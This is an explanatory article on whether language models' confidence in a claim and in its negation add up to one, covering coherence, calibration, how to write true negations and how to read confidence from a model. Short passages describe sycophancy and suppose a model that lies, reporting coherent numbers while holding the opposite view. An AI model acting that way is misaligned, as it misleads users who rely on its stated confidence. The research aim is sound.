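# Do language models' confidence in a claim and in its negation add up?

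## What it means for confidence in a claim and its negation to fit together

The probability of a claim determines the probability of its negation, so a speaker who is 70% sure that a claim is true should be 30% sure that it is false. Language models often break this rule. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) describes a system that gives a claim a 0.7 chance of being supported and a 0.6 chance of not being supported. These numbers are illustrative, but the paper's tests also found real cases in which a model leaned towards "yes" both to the claim being supported and to it not being supported.

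Suppose an encyclopedia's automated checker uses a language model to judge whether a newspaper cutting supports a sentence about the year a bridge opened. An editor wants to see every sentence that has at least an even chance of being unsupported. If the checker asks whether the source supports the sentence, the model answers 0.7, which implies a 0.3 chance that it doesn't, so the sentence passes. If the checker asks whether the source does not support the sentence, the model answers 0.6, so the sentence goes to the editor. The same thing happens at any cut-off between 0.3 and 0.6, so what the checker flags depends on how the question is phrased.

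### The complement rule

Let A be the claim "the source supports the sentence", and not A its negation, "the source does not support the sentence". The complement rule is the law of probability that

P(A) + P(not A) = 1.

A and not A cannot both be true, so the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their separate probabilities. One of them must be true, so that sum is 1. This holds whatever A is about and wherever the probabilities come from, as long as A is either true or false and not A covers everything that A leaves out. For example, if A is the claim that a newspaper cutting supports a sentence about a bridge, not A includes both the case where the cutting contradicts the sentence and the case where it never mentions the bridge.

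Someone who breaks the rule by betting at 0.7 and 0.6 can lose money whether A is true or false. The philosopher James Joyce put forward another argument, based on accuracy, in 1998, and *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) applies it to language models. Accuracy here is measured by the Brier score, which is the sum of each confidence's squared distance from the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower is better. The checker's 0.7 and 0.6 score 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.45 if A is true and 0.49 + 0.16 = 0.65 if A is false. Subtracting 0.15 from each number gives 0.55 and 0.45, which obey the rule and score better in both cases, with 0.405 if A is true and 0.605 if A is false. Joyce proved that for any set of confidences that breaks the laws of probability, there is another set that obeys them and scores better whatever the facts are.

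### How a language model comes to answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns from billions or trillions of examples, and the result is a "base model", in effect a probability distribution over text. In post-training, developers refine the model, partly by showing it more examples and partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. One common version of reinforcement learning bases the rewards on human preferences between answers.

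When asked whether the source supports the sentence and allowed to answer only "yes" or "no", such a model may put 0.7 on "yes" and 0.3 on "no". Those two numbers sum to one because they are the probabilities of the only allowed answers to a single question. The complement rule requires the probability of "yes" to this question and the probability of "yes" to a second question, about not A, to sum to one. The second question is a different string of tokens, so the model computes a new set of probabilities for it. Hofweber and colleagues treat agreement between assenting to a negation and dissenting from the original claim as something one may demand of a rational believer, but their definition of a model's confidence does not guarantee it.

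Training does not build it in either. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that the usual objectives score each answer by itself. Fine-tuning on examples adjusts the model's weights θ to make the sum

Σ log p_θ(y | x)

as large as possible, where x is an input and y the wanted output. Reinforcement learning puts a reward for the model's own answer in place of the logarithm, and still adds up the rewards one input at a time. No term in either sum contains the answer about A together with the answer about not A, so no term falls when the two conflict. Agreement can come about as a by-product, since a model that has learned the right answer to both questions will not contradict itself. Pres and colleagues allow for this, but say it takes enough regularity in the data, a flexible enough model and training data that cover enough ground.

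Ordinary use also makes it harder for a model's answers to fit together, because questions come from different people with no shared context. To reflect this, Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked each question in a separate session when they tested forecasts of share returns. When they put an event and its complement in the same query, the one model they tried this on became more coherent. A model that sees both questions can fit one answer to the other, which it can't do across separate sessions.

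It is debatable whether language models should have to satisfy the complement rule. Hofweber and colleagues argue that base models should not. A base model is meant to match its training text, which contradicts itself, so a model that puts more than 0.5 on both A and not A may be doing its job well. On their view, the rule does apply to models that developers have tuned to be truthful, because Joyce's argument covers anything that aims at the truth. They also raise a doubt about this, since human raters can reward only what they believe to be true. An editor who relies on the checker doesn't need to settle the question, because the editor is using the model's numbers as probabilities, and the probabilities of a claim and its negation cannot sum to 1.3.

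### Confidence, coherence and their neighbours

*Confidence* here means the probability a model gives that a claim is true, however one measures it. It describes the model's responses, and Andrews and Sarkar warn that these may or may not correspond to beliefs in any deeper sense. So when a model's confidence in a claim conflicts with its confidence in the negation, the cause may be what the model has learned or how the confidence was measured.

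A set of confidences is *coherent* if it matches at least one possible probability distribution. For a claim and its negation, this means the two confidences must add up to 1, which is called the complement rule. Testing coherence involves comparing a model's confidences with each other, as *Latent Coherence* (2026) notes, so it doesn't require knowing whether the claim is true. Andrews and Sarkar could therefore test forecasts for a trading day ten years ahead.

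A model has good *calibration* if its confidence matches how often claims are true, so that about 70% of the claims it gives 70% confidence are true. Calibration applies only to a set of claims, not to a single claim. Here, *accuracy* means the share of verdicts that are right, counting confidence above 0.5 as "yes" and below 0.5 as "no". The Brier score is a finer measure because it also depends on how far the confidence is from 0.5.

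*Acquiescence* is a lean towards "yes" whatever the statement says, when the user has expressed no opinion. The idea comes from survey research. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) cites figures that put the effect in people at around 10%, but the models Braun tested leaned towards "no" in English. A lean of 0.15 towards "yes" would raise coherent confidences of 0.55 in a claim and 0.45 in its negation to the checker's 0.7 and 0.6.

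*Sycophancy* is a shift in the answer towards the user's stated view without new evidence. It can be harder to spot. Suppose the editor remarks that the cutting surely backs the sentence up, and the checker moves from 0.55 and 0.45 to 0.75 and 0.25. The new pair still sums to one, as the complement rule requires, so someone can detect the fault only by comparing these answers with the ones the checker gave before the remark.

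*Honesty* is saying what one takes to be true, which is different from being right or being calibrated. Hofweber and colleagues likewise define lying as asserting something contrary to what one believes, and they concede that their method of reading confidence from a model's answers would fail for a model able to lie. A checker could report 0.9 for a claim and 0.1 for its negation, which is coherent, while something inside it amounted to the opposite view. What would count as evidence of that is a later question.

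### Having one without the others

Coherence, calibration and accuracy are easy to confuse because an ideal forecaster has all three. Suppose we ask the checker about A and about not A for each of ten sentences, five of which have a source that supports them. The table shows three possible sets of twenty answers.

| | Confidence in A | Confidence in not A | Sum for each sentence | Right verdicts |
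|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent only | 0.1 on supported sentences, 0.9 on the rest | 0.9 on supported sentences, 0.1 on the rest | 1.0 | 0 of 20 |
| Calibrated only | 0.5 on all ten | 0.6 on five sentences, three of them unsupported; 0.4 on the other five, two of them unsupported | 1.1 or 0.9 | 6 of 10 on not A; none possible on A |
| Accurate only | 0.6 on supported sentences, 0.2 on the rest | 0.2 on supported sentences, 0.6 on the rest | 0.8 | 20 of 20 |

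The coherent checker's numbers fit together perfectly even though it has every case backwards. Andrews and Sarkar give the more extreme example of a forecaster who is certain that all share prices will rise by exactly 150%, and who is coherent on any set of questions.

The calibrated checker's confidence exactly matches how often statements are true: those it gives 0.6 are true three times in five, those it gives 0.4 twice in five, and those it gives 0.5 half the time. Yet none of its ten pairs sums to one. The sums must still average to one, because if a checker is calibrated on both questions, its average confidence in A equals the share of sentences that are supported, its average confidence in not A equals the share that are not, and the two shares add up to one. Calibration on both forms therefore rules out a general lean towards "yes" or "no", but it allows every individual pair to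 sum to something other than one. Calibration on one form does not guarantee even that the sums average to one, and an ordinary evaluation asks each question in only one form.

The accurate checker's verdicts are all right, but its numbers are too close to 0.5. Every claim it gives 0.6 is true, and every claim it gives 0.2 is false.

Real models show some of the same separation. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six base models with versions tuned to follow instructions, and finds that tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average and calibration error by 13.1%. Two other papers suggest a plausible explanation. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that during pre-training, a model that was 70% confident on questions where it was right only 60% of the time could reduce its prediction error by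 lowering that confidence, and that training tends to find such easy improvements. They find that base models are well calibrated when the answers are short, and that tuning by reinforcement learning breaks this. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right is therefore worth 0.3 points on average, so a model optimised for such tests will guess.

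A checker can be both coherent and calibrated without being useful. If it answers 0.5 to all twenty questions, it has both properties but gives the editor no information about any sentence. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) similarly object that a model can achieve calibration by attaching its overall success rate to every answer. Among the fifteen models that Andrews and Sarkar tested, the more coherent ones mostly had better Brier scores too, but this correlation across models does not guarantee that any particular coherent model has a good score.

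Testing a model against the complement rule starts with writing pairs of statements of which exactly one must be true. If both could be true or both false, a sound model will look incoherent. The next step is to measure the model's confidence in each statement, using one of several methods that can disagree, and then score the two numbers together. Varying the wording and adding a user who voices an opinion help to distinguish a bias caused by the question from a fault in what the model has learned. Repairing the answers, or training the model to give better ones, makes sense only after these steps. Someone must then judge whether the model has become more honest or has only learned to produce numbers that sum to one.

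## Writing a claim and a true negation of it

Two statements can test the complement rule only if exactly one of them is true, whatever the facts are. "All swans are white" and "not all swans are white" qualify, because a single black swan makes the claim false and its negation true. "All swans are white" and "no swans are white" don't qualify, because some swans are white and some are black, which makes both statements false. A model with accurate information about swans should therefore give each of these two statements a confidence near 0.

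Logicians call the pair with "not all" *contradictories* and the pair with "no" *contraries*. Contraries cannot both be true, but they can both be false. The reverse fault also occurs: "some swans are white" and "some swans are not white" are both true. For any two statements A and B,

P(A) + P(B) = 1 + P(both true) − P(neither true).

Adding the probabilities of two statements counts a case once if one statement is true, twice if both are, and not at all if neither is. If the statements are contradictories, P(both true) and P(neither true) are 0, so the probabilities sum to 1, as the complement rule says. For any other pair, even a coherent model's confidences may not sum to 1. A model that is certain that some swans are white and others are not will have confidences that sum to 0 for "All swans are white" and "No swans are white", and to 2 for "Some swans are white" and "Some swans are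 not white". A writer can catch most bad pairs by trying to describe a case where both statements are true and a case where neither is.

### Where negations go wrong

| Source of trouble | Claim | Bad negation | Why it fails | Good negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | A man is smoking. | A man is not smoking. | With two men, both can be true. | No man is smoking. |
| Quantifiers | At least three bridges closed. | At least three bridges stayed open. | With ten bridges, both can be true. | Fewer than three bridges closed. |
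| Vague terms | The bridge is long. | The bridge is short. | A middling bridge is neither. | The bridge is not long (with "long" defined as over 500 metres in both statements). |
| False presupposition | The mayor has stopped taking bribes. | The mayor has not stopped taking bribes. | Both suggest that the mayor once took bribes. | Either the mayor never took bribes or the mayor still takes them. |
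| The future | The bridge will reopen by 30 June 2027. | The bridge will reopen after 30 June 2027. | It may never reopen. | The bridge will not reopen by 30 June 2027. |

The *scope* of a negation is the part of the sentence it applies to. Asher and Bhar (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, found the smoking example in a dataset of sentence pairs that earlier researchers had negated by hand. The dataset labeled "a man was not smoking" as contradicting a text in which a man smoked, although both can be true. Asher and Bhar corrected such labels or rewrote the sentences, for instance with "the man" or "no man".

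A "not" can also apply to a small part of a clause. "The bridge opened not long ago" still means that the bridge opened. *Not another Negation Benchmark* (Truong, Cohn and colleagues, 2022) presents a test suite built around such sentences. *Thunder-NUBench* (So, Lee and colleagues, 2025) turns the distinction into a multiple-choice task in which a model must pick the true negation of a sentence. According to Seoul National University, the wrong options include sentences that negate only part of the original, sentences that contradict it without being its negation, and paraphrases.

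Claims with quantifiers such as "all", "some" and "at least three" are hard to negate clearly because an English "not" may apply to the quantifier or to what follows it. "All swans are not white" can mean that no swan is white or that some swan isn't, so a test should negate "All swans are white" as "Not all swans are white".

Vague words need a definition even when the negation is formally correct. A bridge is either "long" or "not long", but a model given the two statements in separate sessions may set the threshold for "long" at 400 metres when judging the first and 600 metres when judging the second. It would then rate both statements as true of a 500-metre bridge, even though it interpreted "not" correctly.

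A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted, and an ordinary negation does not deny it. "A man with blue shoes was not sleeping" still takes for granted that there is a man with blue shoes. Asher and Bhar split such sentences into the part that the negation denies and the part that it leaves unchanged. They then wrote rules to infer how a negated text relates to a second sentence, given the correct labels for the version without negation. On one dataset, the rules were right 94% of the time when they negated only the first part, and 85% when they negated the whole sentence.

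A test can use a claim about the future and its negation as long as one turns out true and the other false. It doesn't have to settle whether the claim is already true or false today, which philosophers since Aristotle have doubted. The claim must describe a definite event and give a full date, since the meaning of "next June" depends on what the model takes today's date to be. The negation must also cover every other outcome. "The share price will fall" is not the negation of "the share price will rise", because the price may stay the same.

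### Four ways to word the complement

Once a writer knows what the negation has to cover, they can insert "not", put "it is false that" in front of the claim, use an opposite, or list the remaining options. Each can be logically correct, but each also changes more than the logic of the claim.

Inserting "not" changes the sentence least, but the result often implies more than the negation of the claim. Tan and Blanco (2026), in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, give the example "John wasn't famous prior to his TV appearance", which suggests that the appearance made him famous. In a question, "not" can also invite agreement with the original claim. An English speaker who asks "Is it not correct that the bridge opened in 1932?" usually expects "yes", meaning that it did.

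Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models yes/no questions about what follows from sentences with words such as "probably" and "might". They varied the form of the question while keeping the content fixed. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Across all the models, accuracy was between 67.6% and 71.4% on questions without a negation, but fell to 58.4% with "Is it false that", 56.0% with "Is it incorrect that" and 29.2% with "Does it not follow that".

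They also compared questions that differed only in using "incorrect" or "invalid" rather than "not correct" or "not valid". Accuracy was 52.3% with the prefix and 33.6% with "not". The accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.5% to 17.5%. In everyday English, a question with "not" can be an invitation to agree. Read that way, the right answers are reversed, and about 82% of Sonnet's answers are right. Sonnet probably read the questions this way, which is a fault in the test as much as in the model. Li and colleagues avoided the problem by asking "Is it true that the label is not X?" instead of "Is the label not X?".

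Putting "It is false that" before a claim negates the whole claim, which prevents most errors of scope, though the negation can still share a presupposition with the claim. But the phrase is clumsy, and it puts the word "false" next to a claim that may be true. That alone might make a model trained on many fact-checks less confident in the claim.

Opposites sound more natural, but many of them are contraries. Someone who isn't happy need not be unhappy, and a source that doesn't support a sentence need not refute it. Opposites with a negative prefix or suffix also vary widely in how common they are. Tan and Blanco collected 214 English expressions of negation, of which 167 were words like "unable" or "careless", and most of these were rare in Wikipedia. Extra training on such words raised the accuracy of BERT-large, an older language model, on a question-answering test from 46.8% to 50.1%.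 The same amount of training on single words such as "not" raised it only to 48.3%, so the form of negation used in training seems to matter.

A writer can negate a claim without a negative word by listing the remaining options. If a label must be "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction", then "not entailment" means "either neutral or contradiction". This works only when the list is complete, and it draws attention to possibilities that "not" leaves unnamed. Psychologists have found that people tend to think an event more likely when someone spells out the ways it could happen. Li and colleagues looked for this effect in Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text, and in Qwen3.8-27B, whose confidence they took from the probabilities it gave "yes" and "no" as the next token. Listing the options had the opposite effect in both models, lowering average confidence by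 0.050 in Jev and 0.063 in Qwen.

### Labels that are already negative

A model can misread a negation even in a sentence with a single "not". In the tests by Li and colleagues, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis, and the label "contradiction" means that the hypothesis is definitely false given the premise. "The label is not contradiction" then means that the hypothesis is not definitely false, so the label could be "entailment" or "neutral". A model that cancels the two negatives, "not" and "false", would read this as "the hypothesis is true", which is close to "entailment" and leaves out "neutral".

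Suppose a model assigns 0.2 to entailment, 0.5 to neutral and 0.3 to contradiction. Its confidence in "not contradiction" should be 0.7. If it treats "not contradiction" as a double negative meaning "entailment", it answers 0.2 instead. Its confidences in "contradiction" and "not contradiction" then sum to 0.5, even though its probabilities for the three labels correctly sum to 1.

Li and colleagues took two precautions against double negatives. In a set of medical questions whose original answers were "yes", "no" and "maybe", they renamed the answers "affirmative", "negative" and "inconclusive", so that no question would ask whether the label was "not no". They also repeated their analysis without the labels "contradiction" and "negative". Qwen's average distance from a sum of 1 then rose from 0.293 to 0.385, because its pairs for those two labels had been its most coherent. Double negatives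 therefore did not cause the incoherence in this case.

### Separating negation from rewording

Negating a sentence changes both its meaning and its wording, and either change may affect a model's confidence. Suppose a model gives 0.70 to "the bridge opened in 1932" and 0.40 to the negation, for a sum of 1.10. If it gives only 0.62 to "1932 was the year in which the bridge opened", which means the same thing, the sum with that version is 1.02. Most of the original excess over 1 could therefore come from sensitivity to rewording in general rather than to "not" in particular.

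In a *paraphrase control*, the tester rewords each claim one or more times without changing its meaning and records how much the model's confidence changes. Errors on negated pairs are evidence of a problem with negation only to the extent that they exceed those changes.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that they had no such control. Their closest substitute is comparing "not X" with "either Y or Z", which mean the same. Jev's confidence in the two differed by 0.060 on average, almost as much as its average error of 0.064 on negated pairs. They also cite an audit of Jev, published as a code repository, that did include paraphrases. When Jev sorted texts by topic, its negation errors were 0.016, no larger than the changes that a paraphrase produced. Jev's small errors may therefore have little to do with negation. Qwen's average error of 0.293 is harder to explain this way, since its confidence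 in "not X" and "either Y or Z" differed by only 0.106.

The negation should also be tested in several wordings. *CXR-ContraBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that read medical images, repeats its test with "Absence of X", "X is not present" and similar wordings to check whether its results depend on the exact phrase "No X". In one set of eight runs with these alternatives, the models still chose contradictory answers in every run, so the original phrase was not the whole cause.

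CondaQA, the question-answering test that Tan and Blanco used, includes a paraphrase control. It groups each passage with edited versions that reword the negation, change its scope or remove it. BERT-large answered every question in a group correctly for 44.9% of the groups with paraphrases, but for only 16.0% of those with a change of scope. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, because a paraphrase doesn't change the right answer, so a model that ignores the edit still gets it right.

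### A dataset of generated pairs

Writing hundreds of pairs by hand is slow, so Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, had a language model write the pairs for their Rational Probabilistic Belief dataset. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for claims with a given chance of being true, from 10% to 90% in steps of ten percentage points. They used a basic prompt and three variations, which asked the model to pose as an expert or to produce historical or scientific claims. Each of the four prompts yielded 200 claims.

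Freedman and Toni removed any of these 800 claims whose text overlapped with another's by at least 90%. They then read the rest and removed those to which nobody could reasonably assign a probability, which left 517. GPT-4o wrote a negation, a narrower version and a broader version of each, following examples the two had written by hand, which brought the total to 2,068 statements. Freedman and Toni checked every generated version and corrected the faulty ones. The models they tested often broke the complement rule on the final pairs of claim and negation.

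One claim is that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people. A narrower version must cover fewer cases and should be less likely than the original without being absurd. Freedman and Toni reject a version which adds that left-handers are also more than twice as tall, since any model would classify this as false. A broader version can include the case where the averages are equal.

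The claim "Left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ" is hard to negate correctly. "Left-handed people have a slightly lower average IQ" is a contrary, because both statements are false if the averages are equal. "Left-handed people do not have a higher average IQ" is also a contrary, because it and the original are both false if the average is *much* higher. A correct negation has to cover lower, equal and much higher averages, and it needs a definition of "slightly" to set where "much higher" begins. A checker who reads quickly could easily accept either of the wrong versions.

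Generating claims with GPT-4o has other weaknesses. Comparing text removes near-copies but keeps claims that say the same thing in different words, so the 517 claims may cover fewer than 517 topics. Freedman and Toni accept this because wording can affect a model's confidence, and they wanted some examples of this effect. Putting 30% in a prompt doesn't make the resulting claim 30% likely, so the dataset can test coherence but not calibration. Freedman and Toni also tested GPT-4o itself, and claims written in its own style may have suited it better than that style suited the other models.

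A more explicit checklist helps with some of this. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) checked whether each of their negated questions was grammatical, had only one meaning, and kept the meaning of the original apart from the negation. For the complement rule, one would also ask, as with the swans, whether both statements can be true and whether both can be false.

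### Must a language model get negation wrong?

Researchers noticed that language models had trouble with "not" well before they began to test the complement rule. In 2020 Kassner and Schütze published fill-in-the-blank sentences with "not" added, to see whether a model would change its answer. Asher and Bhar later tested two models from that period on 51 of these sentences. RoBERTa-large gave the same word with and without "not" in 32 cases, and BERT-large did so in 30. Both completed "A teacher is not most likely teaching at a" with "school".

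Hasan and colleagues describe two 2023 studies that extended the result. Truong and colleagues found that GPT-3 and similar models were often insensitive to negation, and that larger models could be worse, though tuning them to follow instructions helped. García-Ferrero and colleagues built a set of about 400,000 sentences and found that models relied on superficial cues, and that further training reduced this reliance but did not eliminate it. In 2026, Yoon and colleagues found that current models still make the mistake, repeating a correct answer after "not" was added to the question in 37% to 71% of cases. However, none of these studies tests the complement rule, because a blank after "not" has many right answers and the scoring doesn't use a pair of probabilities.

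Asher and Bhar argue that the failure is unavoidable. A language model, they point out, has a probability distribution over *strings*, meaning sequences of tokens, whereas the laws of probability concern *propositions*, meaning what the strings say. Suppose a model has to continue the text "The encyclopedia says that". It might give 0.02 to "the bridge opened in 1932", 0.01 to "the bridge did not open in 1932", and the remaining 0.97 to everything else it could write. All the strings share a total of 1. As soon as any other string has a probability above 0,

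P(A) + P(not A) < 1.

No coherent set of confidences has that property, so Asher and Bhar conclude that the model must show what they call strong hallucination, an error in every possible state of the world. They make a similar argument about logical truths. "Not both Q and not Q" should have probability 1 for every claim Q, but a distribution over separate strings cannot give probability 1 to all these statements.

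The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on the definition of confidence. The proof equates a model's confidence in a claim with the probability that it will write that sentence. That probability is a poor measure of confidence because it also depends on how long the sentence is, how common its words are and whether anyone would bother to say it. "The bridge opened in 1932" and "it was in 1932 that the bridge opened" make the same claim but have very different probabilities. The proof also requires a large gap, because Asher and Bhar define strong hallucination as a *significant* departure from every coherent distribution. A tiny probability for other strings produces only a tiny gap.

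It also assumes that the claim and its negation compete for shares of one total, but they don't when a tester asks the model about each in a separate yes/no question. The two probabilities of "yes" can then sum to anything from 0 to 2, whereas shares of one total could not sum to more than 1. Li and colleagues observed sums both above and below 1. Jev's averaged 1.054, and even Qwen, whose sums were mostly below 1, leaned towards "yes" on both questions in 4 of 480 pairs.

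In their own experiments, Asher and Bhar got different results with yes/no questions. They trained several models to answer questions and then asked about short texts such as "there was no red car". The large versions of BERT and RoBERTa made no mistakes, while the small ones mostly answered "no" to everything. Asher and Bhar attribute the large models' success to the format, in which "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers and exclude each other.

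A weaker version of their argument still holds. A language model processes "not" like any other token, by mixing it into a weighted sum with the rest of the text, so its design doesn't guarantee the complement rule, and neither does its training. A model can still satisfy the rule. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills in which GPT-5 was asked for numerical probabilities, and its answers satisfied the rule almost perfectly.

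## Reading a confidence from the model

A tester has to infer a language model's confidence in a claim from what the model produces, using a procedure called a *readout*. Different readouts can give different confidences for the same model, so every test of the complement rule tests the model and the readout together.

### The probability of "yes" as the next token

The cheapest readout asks a yes/no question and takes the model's probabilities for the next token before the software picks one. Li and colleagues gave Qwen the material to be judged, the question and the instruction "Answer with one word: yes or no." The probability of the single token "Yes" would be too low, because "Yes", "yes" and "yes" with a space in front are different tokens that share the model's agreement. Li and colleagues therefore took the 100 most likely tokens, ignored spaces and capitals, added up the probabilities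 for each answer and rescaled them:

confidence = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

Suppose the encyclopedia's checker gives 0.52 to "Yes", 0.11 to "yes", 0.25 to "No", 0.02 to "no" and 0.10 to everything else. The totals are 0.63 for yes and 0.27 for no, so the confidence is 0.63 / 0.90 = 0.70.

The denominator, 0.90, is worth recording because it is the share of probability that falls on permitted answers. If the missing 0.10 were all agreement phrased differently, the confidence would be 0.73, and if it were all disagreement, 0.63. With 0.07 on yes and 0.03 on no, the formula still gives 0.70, but the other 0.90 could put the confidence anywhere from 0.07 to 0.97. Qwen's median share was 0.968, but on "either Y or Z" questions, 29.8% of the readings had a share below 0.8. The quality of a readout can therefore differ between the two question forms that a test compares.

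This readout uses one token per question, but it requires access to token probabilities, which some hosted services don't provide. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Typed Decision Models*, list earlier findings that the wording of the labels and the order of the options can shift these probabilities. The first token can also disagree with the answer the model would go on to write. For example, a reply that begins "No doubt about it" would count as a denial. Many readings are also near the ends of the scale. After rounding, 18.1% of Qwen's were at or below 0.01, or at or above 0.99.

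### A number the model writes

A tester can also ask the model to state a probability, which gives a *verbalized confidence*. Li and colleagues told Qwen to "Give a probability for each answer" and to reply in JSON. They rescaled the two probabilities to sum to one. If the checker writes 0.80 for yes and 0.35 for no, the rescaled confidence in yes is 0.80 / 1.15 ≈ 0.70. Rescaling hides a contradiction within a single reply, so it makes sense to keep the original numbers too.

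Asking for a written probability works with any model that writes text, and a reply takes only a few more tokens than a "yes". The main distortion is rounding. Qwen's 960 written answers included only eight different values, and 70.1% of the answers were either 0.05 or 0.95.

Rounding can hide an incoherence or exaggerate it. For example, a model might round its confidence to the nearest of 0.05, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.95. If its unrounded confidences in a claim and its negation are 0.60 and 0.52, they sum to 1.12, but the model writes 0.5 for both and appears coherent. If they are 0.64 and 0.40, they sum to 1.04, but the model writes 0.75 and 0.5, which sum to 1.25.

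### The share of sampled answers that agree

Another approach is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. If the checker answers "yes" 11 times out of 16, "no" four times and refuses once, its confidence is 11/15, or 0.73, leaving out the refusal. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) illustrates the same method with an open question. If a model is asked 100 times who directed *Fight Club*, and it names David Fincher 40 times and other directors the rest of the time, its confidence in Fincher is about 40%.

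Open questions need an extra step because different wordings can express the same answer. Matta and colleagues drew 16 answers to each question, discarded refusals and unfinished replies, and had a language model group the rest by meaning. The groups' shares always sum to one, whereas a model's confidence in a claim and in its negation may not, because the tester asks about each in a separate question.

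Sixteen answers cost sixteen times as much as one and still give a rough figure. For a true share c and n usable answers, the standard error is

√(c(1 − c) / n),

which is 0.11 when c is 0.7 and n is 16. Even a perfectly coherent model, with true shares of 0.7 for a claim and 0.3 for its negation, would then miss a sum of 1 by about 0.13 on average. Getting that down to 0.02 takes nearly 700 answers to each question.

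Sampling many times adds little for one-word answers. As Keeling and Street point out, each answer's share of the samples converges on its token probability as the number of samples grows, so a tester who can read those probabilities directly doesn't need to count. Counting is more useful when a service hides the probabilities or when the model writes out some reasoning before it answers.

### Models built to return a probability

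The company TypeSafe released Jev in September 2026. For a yes/no question, which TypeSafe calls a "noul", Jev returns the probability of "yes". The checker would send the newspaper cutting with the question "Is it true that the source supports the sentence?" and might get back 0.70, which needs no rescaling. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), TypeSafe aims for good calibration when it trains Jev.

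Jev is cheap. Li and colleagues paid $0.076 for 3,360 calls, or about two cents per thousand. It has a mild rounding problem of its own. Amir Rafe and Subasish Das found in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) that its probabilities have two decimals, a limit that TypeSafe's documentation doesn't mention. Tang and Zheng report that Jev never returned a zero in 2.4 million answers.

Larger distortions come from the model's training and the wording of the question. In *TypedBench*, Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026) asked Jev to set the priority of customer-support tickets according to a stated rule. Rewording the rule changed Jev's accuracy by up to 24 percentage points. Jev was generally underconfident in their main tests. But when they deleted the line that gave the customer's tier, so that two priorities fitted equally well, it still gave one of them an average probability of 0.89,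 although each should have received about 0.5.

A probability in the right format is therefore not necessarily calibrated, as *Jev-IDS* (2026) notes in a study of network intrusion detection. The way it is obtained may not be new either. Tang and Zheng describe several open models with the same interface that restrict an ordinary language model's next-token probabilities to the permitted answers. Jev's design is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it does something similar.

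### A classifier on the model's activations

All of these readouts use a model's output. A *probe* uses its *activations* instead, the lists of numbers that the network computes on the way to an answer. The tester collects activations for statements already labelled true or false and trains a small classifier to tell them apart. A common form is

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where h is the list of activations for a statement, and w and b are the weights and the constant that the classifier has learned. If w·h + b comes to 0.85 for the claim about the bridge, the confidence is 0.70. If it comes to 0.41 for the negation, the confidence is 0.60, so a probe can break the complement rule too.

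The tester needs access to the model's activations and labelled examples for training the probe. *Type-Safe Decision Frameworks for Agentic 5G Control* (2026) describes a tool, AnyJev, that fits a classifier of this general kind to a language model's activations using 100 to 300 labelled examples for each question layout. Once trained, a probe adds almost no computation to running the model.

The typical problem with probes is that they may pick up something other than the model's view of the claim. Keeling and Street accept that probes predict truth better than chance, which shows that the activations contain information about truth, but they note that a model with *desires* that happened to correlate with the truth would give the same result. Hofweber and colleagues make a similar point about information in general, using the example that tracks in the snow carry information about the local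 wildlife without the snow knowing anything about it. Some researchers train probes on pairs of claims and negations without labels, a method that will be relevant later to judging honesty.

### Settings that change the reading

**Sessions.** Suppose the checker would give 0.7 to the claim and 0.6 to the negation in separate sessions. In one conversation, it can see its first answer and subtract it from 1 to get the second. If the claim comes first, it answers 0.7 and then 0.3. If the negation comes first, it answers 0.6 and then 0.4. Each pair sums to 1, as the complement rule requires, but the checker's confidence in the claim is 0.7 in one conversation and 0.4 in the other. A test in one conversation therefore shows that a model can make its answers add up. Separate sessions are needed to test whether they add up when the model can't see its first answer.

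In a conversation, a model has access to its earlier answers, but this is not always true when several questions are sent in one request. Jev, for example, evaluates each question in a request without access to its answers to the others. When Li and colleagues sent it ten related questions at once, in shuffled order, its average error on negated pairs was almost the same as with separate requests. The open decoder models that Sharma and colleagues tested also gave the same answers whether or not the request included other questions.

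Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer. Li and colleagues turned this off for Qwen, which keeps the first-token readout simple but may understate what the model can do. With reasoning on, the next-token probability depends on the reasoning before it. Suppose that in seven out of ten attempts a model concludes "yes" and then gives "yes" a probability of 0.98, while in the other three it concludes "no" and gives "yes" only 0.03. Any single attempt looks nearly certain, but the average probability of "yes" is 0.695.

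The average over repeated runs is a better measure of confidence than a single run, and the difference matters when comparing a claim with its negation. Suppose a model's reasoning ends in "yes" 70% of the time for a claim and 30% of the time for its negation. The model is coherent on average, but if a tester runs each question once, in separate sessions, it will accept both statements in 21% of cases and reject both in another 21%. So with reasoning on, a tester has to repeat each question before concluding that the model is incoherent.

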